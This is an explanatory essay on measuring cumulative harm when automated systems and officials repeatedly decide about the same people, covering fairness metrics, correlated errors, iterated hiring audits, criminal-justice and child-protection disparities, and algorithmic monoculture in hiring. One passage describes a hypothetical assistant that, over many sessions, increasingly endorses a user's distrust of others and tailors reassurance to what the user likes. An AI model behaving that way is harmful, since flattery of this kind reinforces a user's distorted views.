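# Measuring cumulative harm when AI systems decide repeatedly about the same people

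## How automated decisions are scored one at a time, and what that misses

An automated decision is a judgment about a person that software wholly or largely makes. Employers use such software to screen job applications, lenders use it to set credit limits, and public agencies use it to check benefit claims. Most people subject to it are evaluated repeatedly. A job seeker may send forty applications in a season, and if the employers buy from the same few vendors, one product may screen a large share of them. A lender may rescore its customers every month, and a benefits office may run the same fraud check each time a claim is renewed. Someone who consults an AI assistant every day receives hundreds of answers a year. Few of these answers are official decisions, but many influence a decision. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) names frequency, or how often a system evaluates people, as one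 of four aspects of timing that debates about automated decisions have tended to neglect in favour of inputs and outputs.

Automated decision systems are usually scored with per-decision metrics, such as error rates or gaps in acceptance rates. An evaluator computes these over decisions without tracking which ones concern the same person, so they don't show how often any one person is affected. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical properties of AI from 257 computing papers. Of the 367 that concerned fairness, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. The search covered papers up to August 2023, so the count may underrepresent more recent work. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, had already called most existing notions of algorithmic fairness "one-shot". *Individual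 Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) likewise describes the original notion of individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment, as static. Among tests of AI assistants, even benchmarks that target human outcomes often score isolated responses, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026).

### The standard metrics

Most per-decision metrics for a yes-or-no system use only two facts about each decision: whether the person was actually qualified and whether the system accepted them. The *false rejection rate* is the share of qualified people whom the system turns away, so if it rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants, the rate is 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a given property whom the system marks as having it, so a fraud check that flags 6 of 200 honest claimants has a rate of 3%. Whether a false positive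 hurts the person depends on what counts as a positive. In a fraud check it may cost an honest claimant money, whereas in a hiring screen it gives an unqualified applicant an interview.

Other metrics compare groups. *Demographic parity* holds when the system accepts the same share of each group, say 30 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men. *Equal opportunity* requires equal acceptance rates only among qualified people. A screen that accepts 45 of 50 qualified women and 90 of 100 qualified men satisfies it, because both rates are 90%, regardless of how it treats unqualified people. *Calibration* requires predicted risks to match actual rates, so among 100 borrowers to whom a model assigns a 20% risk of default, about 20 should default.

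US employers also use the *four-fifths rule*, a rougher measure related to demographic parity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted it with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the current guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives an example in which an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The rate for Black applicants is half the rate for white applicants, well under four-fifths.

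The agencies describe this as a rule of thumb and give an example of how it can fail. Suppose a bar on anyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%, so the rule does not flag the difference, even though Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and the difference matters in practice.

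The rule may not survive long as federal policy. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, though it noted that they were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had issued no final rule when that account appeared. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reported that experts advised employers not to abandon adverse-impact analysis in the meantime.

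Another limitation of the rule, unrelated to the constitutional dispute, is that it doesn't track repeated decisions about the same person. The guidelines do look beyond a single test. An agency first examines the total selection process for a job, meaning the combined effect of the application form, written test, interview and other steps. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, it may also consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere. Both steps pool more decisions into the same group rates, so an employer could follow them fully without learning whether it rejected the same people in March and June.

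### A thousand people and ten decisions

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each face ten decisions by a system with a false rejection rate of 10% at every decision. The system makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of which are wrongful rejections, but the 10% rate does not determine how those rejections are distributed among the 1,000 people.

Suppose first that the errors are independent, so that at each decision 100 people are wrongly rejected at random. A person avoids wrongful rejection at any one decision with probability 0.9, and at all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. About 65% of people are therefore wrongly rejected at least once. The probability that a given person is wrongly rejected all ten times is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

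Now suppose the errors have a fixed cause. For example, the software cannot read a certain CV layout, and the same 100 people use that layout every time. The software rejects those 100 people all ten times and never rejects the other 900.

| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if errors always strike the same 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 349 | 900 |
| 1 | 387 | 0 |
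| 2 | 194 | 0 |
| 3 | 57 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

To check the other metrics, suppose the example also includes 1,000 unqualified applicants, of whom the system accepts 100 at each decision. Suppose also that two groups, A and B, each contain half of the qualified people, half of the unqualified people and half of the errors of each kind. At every decision, in both versions, the false rejection rate and the false positive rate are both 10%. The system accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity and gives a four-fifths ratio of exactly 1. It accepts 450 of the 500 qualified people in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. If it assigns a 90% probability of being qualified to everyone it accepts and a 10% probability to everyone it rejects, it is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the 1,000 people it accepts and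 100 of the 1,000 it rejects are qualified. An auditor who had all these figures for all ten decisions could not tell the two versions apart.

A grid shows why. It has a row for each qualified person, a column for each decision, and a 1 wherever the system wrongly rejects someone. Per-decision metrics depend on the column totals, split by group if necessary, while each row shows what happened to one person. Shuffling the 1s within a column among qualified members of the same group leaves every column total unchanged but can completely change the row totals. A person's *decision history* extends their row to include, in order, all the decisions about them within a stated period and set of systems. A *person-level measure* is a statistic that an evaluator computes first for each person over their history and then summarises across people. One example is the share of people with five or more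 wrongful rejections, which is about 0.2% in the first version and 10% in the second.

Suppose each person faces ten decisions, each with a 10% chance of wrongful rejection, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's errors at any two decisions. The average number of wrongful rejections per person is 1 for any ρ, but the variance is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 9ρ), which rises from 0.9 when errors are independent to 9 when they always fall on the same people. Metrics that score each decision separately provide no information about ρ.

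Errors in real systems can be far from independent. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examined models that classify magnified images of skin and found 823 images that every model got wrong. In 100,000 random reshufflings that treated each image as equally likely to attract an error, the number was typically between 0 and 3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 32 language models that labelled items from three datasets. All 32 disagreed with the human reference label on 38, 8 and 4 items in the three datasets, where independent errors would produce far fewer than one such item. Both papers compare many models' judgments of the same image or sentence, so neither measures what happens to a person over time. The second paper also notes that some items are harder than others, which would produce clustering even if the models shared no flaw.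 A person with a hard-to-read file suffers the same loss whatever the explanation, but the remedy depends on it, because a different model may correct an error peculiar to the first but will not help much if the file is ambiguous to everybody. In hiring, the extreme outcome is systemic rejection, in which one person is rejected for every position they applied for.

Group comparisons do not solve this problem, even when they cover many decisions. In the arrest-record example, if ten employers all apply the same bar, they reject the same applicants each time. 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants then have no chance at any of the ten, while the ratio of pass rates stays at 94% throughout. If the employers instead used ten unrelated screens that had the same pass rates but rejected applicants at random, almost no one would fail all ten. However, only 35% of Hispanic applicants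 would pass every screen, compared with 66% of white applicants, a ratio of about 52%. The group gap in clean records is therefore much larger in the second case, even though almost no one is shut out by all ten employers.

Per-decision metrics have practical advantages. An employer can compute them from its own files, without linking anyone's identity across companies, and the result identifies a single responsible party. A person-level measure may require records that no one organisation holds, and linking those records creates privacy risks.

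### Cumulative harm and its three routes

*Cumulative harm* is the total loss to one person from a series of decisions, including losses that arise because earlier decisions changed later ones. It can happen in three ways.

In the thousand-person example, harm accumulates through *repetition*, meaning that the same person receives the same wrong or adverse decision again and again. For example, a fraud check might mistake a claimant for a namesake with a conviction, and repeat the error at every renewal even if nothing about the claimant has changed.

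*Compounding* occurs when one decision changes a person's circumstances in a way that makes the next decision about them less favorable. For example, a bank wrongly refuses someone a small loan. The applicant borrows elsewhere at a much higher rate, misses one of the larger payments, and then applies to a second bank with a worse credit record. The second bank's refusal may be accurate given that record. An error rate would count one mistake and one correct decision, although the second refusal would not have happened without the first. Compounding can therefore be even harder to detect in per-decision metrics than repetition.

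*Feedback* occurs when decisions shape the data used to make later ones. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predictive policing, where a higher initial allocation of police to one area leads to more reported incidents there, which in turn justifies more police. This can harm a resident who was not the subject of any earlier decision, because the data concern the area. Feedback can also distort the data used to judge whether decisions were right. A lender never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly count how many of those refusals were wrong.

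The routes can combine, particularly when someone uses an AI assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. If this goes on for many sessions, the assistant may endorse the user's version of events each time and, as it picks up which interpretations the user likes, offer reassurance that fits them better and better. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants generally behave this way. It also argues that repetition is not harmful in itself, since it can equally strengthen learning or provide useful support, so an assessment must specify an adverse outcome before looking for accumulation. The same requirement applies to screening and credit. If an applicant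 is correctly refused ten loans they could not have repaid, the refusals are unwelcome, but whether they add up to a harm depends on what the applicant would have had otherwise.

A harm can be large in total without being cumulative in this sense. A badly designed web form that takes an extra minute from each of a million people wastes nearly two years of human time, but no one loses much. The independent version of the thousand-person example is somewhat like this, because most of the loss falls on people who are harmed only once or twice.

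Delayed harm is different from accumulated harm. Gohar and colleagues use the term *delayed impact* when the effect of a decision appears gradually or after a significant lag, as when a bank approves a loan the borrower cannot afford and the borrower defaults two years later. Li and colleagues observe that an investigator can still go back and examine the event that caused a delayed harm, but has to look for an accumulated harm in a pattern. A delayed impact becomes a step in compounding when it affects another decision, for example if the borrower is then refused a flat because of the default.

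Harm can be severe without being cumulative. If an agency wrongly stops a family's payments once, the family may lose their home, which is as serious as anything ten smaller decisions might do. A per-decision audit can catch that case without a decision history, provided it weights errors by their consequences.

### How the loss grows from one decision to the next

The example so far counts rejections, but the harm people suffer is lost income, housing and time. Whether concentrating rejections on the same people makes the total harm worse depends on how a person's loss grows with the number of rejections. If every wrongful rejection causes one unit of loss, no matter who is rejected, both versions of the example produce a total loss of 1,000 units.

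Suppose instead that each person has savings that absorb the first two rejections, and that they lose one unit for every rejection after that. When errors are independent, 57 people lose one unit, 11 lose two and a couple lose more, for a total of about 85. When errors always strike the same 100 people, each of them loses eight units, for a total of 800. A tenth rejection harms a person far more than a first because their savings have run out.

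The ranking reverses under the opposite assumption, that a person loses everything at stake with the first rejection and nothing more with later ones. Independent errors then ruin about 651 people and concentrated errors ruin 100, so concentrating losses is not always worse. For a fixed number of rejections, concentrating them raises the total loss if each further rejection adds more loss than the last, and lowers it if each adds less. This is a form of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

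Actual losses probably combine the two shapes, rising steeply once savings run out and flattening when a person stops looking for work. If savings cover the first two rejections and losses flatten after the sixth, the totals become about 85 for independent errors and 400 for concentrated ones. The gap is half what it was but still large. The points where losses steepen and flatten have to be measured, and they will differ between a graduate living with parents and a tenant with two children.

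The harm also depends on timing. Li and colleagues note that the same actions may have different consequences in a different order, and that a later response can correct an earlier mistake. Suppose two people each receive three wrongful rejections in a year. One is rejected in three consecutive months and exhausts her savings, while the other finds temporary work after the second rejection and rebuilds some savings before the third. Their losses differ even though they had the same number of rejections, so a decision history has to preserve the order of events. For personalised assistants, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that what people perceive as harmful can also change with their situation, their knowledge and their history with a system, so a reply that didn't bother a user in the first week may hurt in the tenth.

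## Evidence that disadvantage accumulates across human decisions

Most evidence on how disadvantage accumulates comes from studies of people judging other people. The sociologist Merton (1968) argued in *The Matthew effect in science* that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which whoever has will receive more, and whoever has little will lose even that. Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly described getting too much credit for joint work.

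Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes a case that comes close to a natural experiment. In 1966 the biologists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers from a joint project, back to back in the same journal, and took turns as senior author. By 1985 Lewontin's paper had about 525 citations and Hubby's about 310. Lewontin was much better known than Hubby among the population geneticists who read the papers. His reputation may not explain the whole gap, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's described the results, which readers may have found more useful.

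Merton used the term *cumulative advantage* for a longer process than a single misallocation of credit. An early success brings a better post, better equipment and better colleagues, which make the next success more likely. Disadvantage accumulates in the same way, starting at school. Schools reward children who are bright for their age, so slow starters get less support, may come to accept the low estimate of their ability, and are more likely to drop out if their families are poor. Merton could not say how many people this affects, because nobody observes the talent of late bloomers who never got to develop it.

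He expected gaps to widen only "until dampened by countervailing processes". If advantage simply compounded, he pointed out, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller should have had nearly all of America's Nobel laureates, but they had about a third. The early evidence on individual careers was also mixed. A comparison of some 2,000 American scientists at different career ages found that both publications and citations were more unequal among the older ones. A later study used real cohorts of chemists and biochemists and found that inequality grew in publications but not in citation rates.

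A chapter of the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) applies similar reasoning to race in the United States. It identifies three ways discrimination can accumulate: across generations, as when a parent's low income limits a child's schooling; across stages within one domain, as when a biased performance review reduces the chance of promotion; and across domains, as when segregated housing puts jobs out of reach. The first extends beyond any one person's decision history and raises a moral question about inherited disadvantage that measurement alone cannot settle. The other two are forms of compounding, and some of the chapter's examples are also close to feedback. For instance, a teacher's low expectations may depress a pupil's results, which then confirm the stereotype for the next teacher.

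The chapter warns that "episodic" measures, which look for discrimination at one place and time, may provide very little information about this process. An analyst who finds small effects at hiring, evaluation and promotion could dismiss each one and miss a large cumulative difference. According to the National Research Council, American legal standards have the same weakness because they treat discrimination as an event and give little weight to what happened earlier or elsewhere. The four-fifths rule treats discrimination in this way.

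The committee called the chapter "necessarily quite speculative" and found very few studies that credibly measured an act of discrimination and then traced its effects over time. Much of the evidence it cites is consistent with accumulation but doesn't establish it. One study found that wage gaps between Black and white college graduates were small when they were first hired and grew in later years, which could have other explanations. Among children in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district who had scored in the top tenth in second grade, white pupils were about four times as likely as Black pupils to be in the highest English track by eighth grade. That gap remained after adjustment for prior achievement and family background, but it is still an association and may not have been caused by discrimination.

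Some of the cited research shows that a very large initial disadvantage can shrink rather than accumulate. Descendants of enslaved people caught up with descendants of free Black people in literacy and occupation within two generations of the Civil War. Both groups lived under severe discrimination during that time, so this comparison is not evidence about the gap between Black and white Americans.

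### Small biases on a promotion ladder

The Council illustrates how small effects add up with a computer simulation from *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996). The simulated company has eight levels, with 500 jobs at the bottom and 10 at the top, and starts with equal numbers of men and women at every level. Each employee has a performance score, with a small bonus added to men's scores. In each round, 15% of employees leave at random, and the highest scorers from the level below fill the vacancies. This repeats until none of the original employees remain. Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs when sex accounted for 1% of the variation in scores, and 29% when it accounted for 5%.

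One per cent of the variation in scores corresponds to an average gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for how widely scores spread. A gap of that size matters most among the highest and lowest scores. If an employer ranked equal numbers of men and women on such scores and picked the top 1% in a single step, women would get about 37% of the places, nearly the same share as in the simulation. The simulation's result therefore depends heavily on how few people reach the top, and perhaps less on the number of decisions along the way.

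Disadvantage accumulates differently when bias enters afresh at each step. Suppose women's chance of each promotion is 5% lower than men's in relative terms, and reaching the top takes seven promotions. A woman's chance of reaching the top is then 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of a man's. The gap grows from 5% to about 30% only because the biased decision is repeated. This calculation assumes that the bias is the same at every level and that nobody corrects for it.

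The simulation also depends on assumptions of this kind. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* replicated it and found that the male advantage appears only after decades of typical promotion cycles, and only if the gap in average ratings stays constant, ratings vary equally among men and among women, and people leave at a low, steady and random rate. The bias had less effect when departures depended more strongly on performance. Differences between men and women in the spread of scores could also matter more than differences in the average.

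*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which shares two authors with the original study, reached a partly similar result. A bonus for men produced the strongest stratification, but a wider spread in men's scores produced a similar pattern without any bonus. Higher attrition among women, career delays and an external labour market did not produce strong stratification by themselves, though they could add to it. An observer who saw only the final shortage of women at the top could not tell whether a biased bonus or a difference in spread had caused it. *From bias to exclusion* (Martell, Emrich and Robison-Cox, 2012) still defends the general claim, proposing that segregation across a whole organisation can emerge from many individuals who each favour men only slightly.

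This evidence shows what could happen under stated rules. In a real company, a small disadvantage may fade as managers get to know someone's work. A later manager may offset it by discounting a review from a colleague with a reputation for bias. The employee may appeal or move to a fairer employer. Any of these can keep a small disadvantage from growing, so a claim that disadvantages accumulate requires data on what later decision-makers actually did.

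### The iterated audit

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) devised an experiment to collect such data. They define *direct discrimination* as unequal treatment at one decision, as when an employer treats two applicants with the same file differently because of their group. *Systemic discrimination* is inequality caused by direct discrimination at other decisions. The employer may treat identical files identically, but people who started out equally qualified no longer have identical files. *Total discrimination* is the two together.

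Let A(g, s) be the probability that an employer accepts a person from group g with file s. Direct discrimination for a given file is A(white, s) − A(Black, s). Total discrimination is the difference in average outcomes between white and Black people who had the same qualifications at the starting point, including any difference that arises because earlier decisions changed their files. Systemic discrimination is total discrimination minus average direct discrimination.

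The amount of systemic discrimination a researcher finds depends on which earlier decisions they include. A researcher who includes only hiring for a first job will find less than one who also includes schooling, if schools discriminated too. Differences that arise outside the chosen decisions do not count.

Bohren and colleagues also separate two ways in which an earlier decision can weaken a person's record. It may leave the person equally able but with less evidence of it, such as less experience to list on a CV. Or it may leave them less able, because they missed the training that came with the job. In the second case, a later employer who rejects them may be judging them accurately, as with the second bank in the loan example.

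In an ordinary audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. This measures only direct discrimination. Adding up the results of several such audits does not give total discrimination, because they do not show how much the outcome of one decision affects the next. An *iterated audit* measures that effect. A tiny bias in an internship programme could do great damage if later employers refuse everyone without an internship, while a large bias could do little if those employers know about it and allow for it.

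The first experiment concerned entry-level jobs at car-related firms, the sector where earlier research had found the largest racial gap in callbacks. According to the 2024 draft of the paper, the researchers worked in four steps.

Researchers first sent out applications with no work experience, under distinctively white or Black names. Employers called back 25.6% of the white applicants and 13.2% of the Black applicants. The difference was 12.4 percentage points, or 13 after adjustment for city.

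Next they sent applications with one line about experience at a similar firm. The rates rose to 31% and 27%, so the gap fell to 4 points. Experience raised the rate by about 10 points on average across the two groups.

Because not every callback leads to a job offer, the researchers then surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of callbacks lead to an offer for applicants without experience and 71% for applicants with it. Race made no significant difference at this stage. Finally, they counted local openings, because an applicant with many places to apply can absorb more rejections, and found that the median area had eight.

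Bohren and colleagues combine these figures to estimate that, at the median number of openings, direct discrimination makes up only about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring, and systemic discrimination makes up the rest. A conventional audit of experienced applicants would have found the 4-point gap but missed the unequal chances people had to gain experience.

As a simplified calculation, suppose each person applies to eight employers who decide independently, then to eight more, whether or not they got a job in the first round.

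| Chance of | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A callback without experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| A callback with experience | 31% | 27% |
| At least one first-round offer from eight applications | 70% | 45% |
| At least one second-round offer from eight applications | 82% | 62% |

The total gap in the second round is 20 points. If Black applicants had gained experience as often as white applicants, but second-round employers had still treated them as they did, 71% of Black applicants would have received an offer. By this calculation, about 9 of the 20 points are systemic and 11 are direct, which is close to the published split.

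The split can also be calculated in the opposite order, by giving white applicants the lower rate of experience that Black applicants had. Their chance of an offer then falls from 82% to 78%, so only 4 of the 20 points are systemic. The two answers differ because experience raised callbacks by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 points for white ones. The paper acknowledges that the order can matter and also gives an average of the two. The 20-point total is the same in either order and is probably the safer number to quote.

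Systemic discrimination also depends on the number of openings and is largest when that number is moderate. With very few jobs, hardly anyone gains experience, so there is little difference in experience to carry forward, and with a great many, almost everyone eventually finds a first job. Bohren and colleagues therefore think help with first jobs would do most good between these extremes. This reasoning assumes that employers decide separately, which they don't if one vendor's software screens applicants for all the openings.

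Because the researchers assigned names and experience themselves, the callback gaps show that the name on the application changed the response. The estimate that half of the discrimination is systemic is less certain, because no real applicant went through both rounds. The researchers linked the rounds using a model, a count of vacancies and the managers' own estimates. The experiment was also fairly small, at 1,001 applications. The racial gap fell with experience by about 8 points after adjustment for city, but the standard error is more than 4 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 17 points.

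The second experiment tests the link more directly. Earlier research had found that people describe similarly qualified men and women differently in recommendation letters, and that language models do the same. The researchers gave a language model CVs for technical jobs that differed only in whether the name was male or female, and asked it to write recommendation letters. The men's letters emphasized independence and leadership more. The model wrote that one man had "independently spearheaded" projects, while a woman had "reliably developed and maintained" software.

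They then made three sets of applications. Set A had male names and letters that the model had written for men. Set B had the same letters, with only the names and pronouns changed to female ones. Set C had female names and letters that the model had written for women. Each of 296 hiring managers rated how likely they were to advance four candidates and what hourly wage they expected to pay each one. The candidates were fictitious, but the managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to match the managers with real job seekers.

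Women with women's letters scored 29% of a standard deviation lower than men with men's letters on the chance of advancing, and 31% lower on wages. When women had the men's letters, the gap was small and not statistically significant, and on wages it slightly favoured the women. Nearly all of the discrimination therefore came from the letters. An audit that compared only men and women with the men's letters would have correctly cleared the managers but missed the harm to the applicants.

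This design supports a causal claim about the letters more firmly than the first design supports its split, because real managers responded to the complete output of the earlier stage. But it covers only one link between two decisions, and it does not show how often referees or applicants use language models for such letters, or whether the disadvantage would persist after an interview.

### Following cases through the courts

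Criminal cases, unlike the audits, involve a series of official decisions about real people. Police decide whether to take someone into custody, a judge decides whether to hold them before trial, and prosecutors and courts then decide on charges, pleas and sentences. *Cumulative Disadvantage* (Kutateladze, Andiloro and colleagues, 2014) examined 185,275 cases from the Manhattan district attorney's office. Black and Latino defendants were more likely than white defendants to be detained before trial, to receive a plea offer that included time in custody, and to end up incarcerated. They were also more likely to have their cases dismissed.

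The dismissals could mean that prosecutors corrected for earlier unfairness, but they could also be a sign of that unfairness. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, more of those cases should later be dismissed, and those arrested will still have been through an arrest and perhaps some weeks in jail. The study's regressions adjust for recorded differences between cases, so they establish associations at each stage. They cannot show that race caused a decision, or that a decision at one stage changed the next.

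Among 34,814 drug defendants in populous US counties between 1990 and 2006, racial disparities in sentence length were not especially large. Larger disparities arose at earlier stages, where officials have more discretion, and through indirect pathways. With other factors held at their average, a white defendant had a 28.5% chance of pretrial detention, compared with about 37.5% for a Black defendant and 40% for a Latino defendant. An audit of sentence length alone would have detected little of this disparity. These figures are also associations.

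In 2026 a team from Justice System Partners, a US research organisation, published reports on Pima County in Arizona (Kotlaja, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), New Orleans and San Francisco. The team expressed disparities as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of an outcome were 50% higher for Black people than for white people, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and, where the records allowed, the charges.

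| Outcome | Pima County | New Orleans | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody instead of a citation at arrest | 1.8 | no data | no data |
| Detention before trial | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Diversion to a treatment or similar programme | no data | no data | 0.86 |
| Conviction | 0.85 | 0.89 (municipal court), 1.20 (district court) | 0.92 |
| Incarceration after conviction | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.51 | 1.00 (not significant) |

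New Orleans is the only place where disadvantage seems to grow fairly steadily, and even there the municipal court shows the opposite pattern. In Pima County and San Francisco, the gap is clearest at the start, reverses at conviction and disappears at sentencing. Odds ratios can also make a gap look bigger than it is. Officers in Pima County took nearly everyone into custody, so the odds ratio of 1.8 for arrests there corresponds, in a typical felony case, to a 98.5% chance of custody for a Black person and 97.3% for a white person.

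The agencies in Pima County and New Orleans had no shared identifier for individuals, so the team ran a separate regression for each stage on a different set of cases. In Pima County, the jail records covered only misdemeanours and the court records only felonies. The table therefore does not describe anyone's decision history at these two sites, and the data cannot show whether the people who lost out at one stage also lost out at the next. Kotlaja and colleagues acknowledge this, and at one point write that disparities "do not compound linearly". But in discussing Pima County they also write that small early disparities "multiply", which separate regressions on unconnected records cannot establish.

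In San Francisco, unlike the other sites, researchers could link 11,111 cases from jail booking to outcome, which they sorted into eight pathways. The harshest was detention, no diversion, conviction and incarceration, and the most lenient was release followed by diversion. After adjustment, the chance of the harshest pathway was 25.9% for a Black defendant and 26.0% for a white defendant. The chance of the most lenient pathway was 1.5% for a Black defendant and 2.4% for a white defendant.

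Black defendants had 41% higher odds of detention, but their lower conviction rate offset this earlier disadvantage, so the linked records show no Black–white gap in the worst overall outcome. Black defendants still had less access to the easiest way out of the system, and a defendant whose case ends without a conviction may already have lost a job while in jail. Kotlaja and colleagues again conclude that disparities multiply, but their pathway figures support the narrower claim that disadvantage remained at some stages and on some routes through the system and cancelled out in others.

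Missing cases further limit the findings. The linked sample leaves out 42.5% of the bookings that had full demographic information. It also includes only people whom police jailed and prosecutors charged, so it can't capture unequal treatment that began on the street. The team suggests that such treatment explains the lower conviction rates, because officials may already have filtered out the weaker cases against white suspects, leaving only the more serious ones. That is plausible, but the data don't test it.

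*Understanding the Impact of Racial and Ethnic Disparities from Arrest to Sentencing*, a summary of the project by CUNY ISLG, the City University of New York institute that manages the research, calls pretrial detention the "highest leverage" decision point. Research on quasi-randomly assigned judges suggests that detention makes a guilty plea more likely, but the three reports themselves cannot be used to rank the stages by their causal effect.

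### Screeners and investigators in child protection

The filtering problem is easier to handle when chance determines who makes each decision. *Discrimination in Multiphase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) uses such a setting, Michigan's child protection service, and covers more than 200,000 allegations between 2008 and 2019. Someone who suspects abuse or neglect calls a state hotline, where a screener decides whether the report deserves an investigation. If it does, a local investigator visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care. The service assigns both officials almost at random, so strict and lenient screeners receive similar calls on average.

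The researchers wanted to compare Black and white children who faced the same risk at home, measured by whether a child left at home would become the subject of another investigation within six months. This outcome is observable only for children who stayed home, much as a lender observes repayment only from people it lends to. But calls are assigned to screeners almost at random, so each screener's calls involve similar children on average. If a screener's calls almost never lead to foster care, nearly all the children in them stay home, and their later records can be used to estimate the average risk among all reported children of each race. Where no such screener exists, Baron and colleagues extrapolate from the screeners who come closest. They then use these averages to correct the raw racial gaps in screening and placement.

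At equal risk, screeners sent calls about Black children to investigators 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children, a relative difference of 8%. Among the cases they received, investigators placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points more often, a relative difference of 50%. Over both stages together, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care, though the absolute gap was only 1.1 points because placement is rare. Investigators widened the relative gap even though they had nearly all the information that screeners had and up to 30 days to use it.

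Screeners accounted for between 13% and 19% of the final disparity and investigators for the rest. As in the hiring audit, the range depends on the order of subtraction. This evidence is stronger than the court regressions because near-random assignment helps separate the officials' behaviour from differences in their cases. It is less direct than an experiment that changes the name on a file, because the families' race was not randomly assigned, and it relies on a proxy for risk. A new investigation begins with another call and another screener, so the proxy could carry some of the same bias, although the results held up under a wide range of alternatives.

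It is unclear who the disparity harms. Among children who would have faced another investigation if left at home, placement rates were 8.5% for Black children and 4.5% for white children. Among children who would not have faced one, the racial gap was small and statistically insignificant. Earlier research in Michigan found that children at risk of further maltreatment who were placed in foster care suffered less later maltreatment, did better at school and had fewer criminal convictions as adults. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that the children harmed may be white children in dangerous homes, whom mostly white investigators were too reluctant to remove.

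## The same people rejected by many users of one algorithm

The officials and managers in these studies judged people separately. Two managers may share a prejudice, but because each reads the file, one may notice what the other missed. Software can remove this second reading when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, a situation called *algorithmic monoculture*. If the algorithm misreads a CV at one firm, it will probably misread the same CV at the next. The harm accumulates as the applicant is rejected repeatedly, but each firm sees only its own rejection.

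Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

Early theory on monoculture focused more on losses to employers. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both. Both may rationally choose the shared algorithm and still hire worse people on average than if they had kept their own, because two independent judgments contain more information than one. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman turned to the applicants, arguing that shutting people out of many opportunities is a problem even if they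 do not belong to any one recognised group. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Creel and others, proposed that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, will tend to fail the same people. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) then looked for this pattern in machine-learning systems already in use.

Systemic rejection occurs when a person is rejected everywhere they apply. Some of it happens by bad luck, even among decision-makers with nothing in common, so detecting the effect of a shared algorithm requires a standard of comparison. The *independence baseline* is the rate of systemic rejection expected if each decision about a person were statistically independent of the others.

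### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large measurement of systemic rejection by hiring software in actual use. The data come from pymetrics, a company that sells screening software, and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant had one ID across all employers, so the researchers could link decisions about the same person in a way that no single employer's files would allow.

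Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and lower ones as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were rated "do not recommend".

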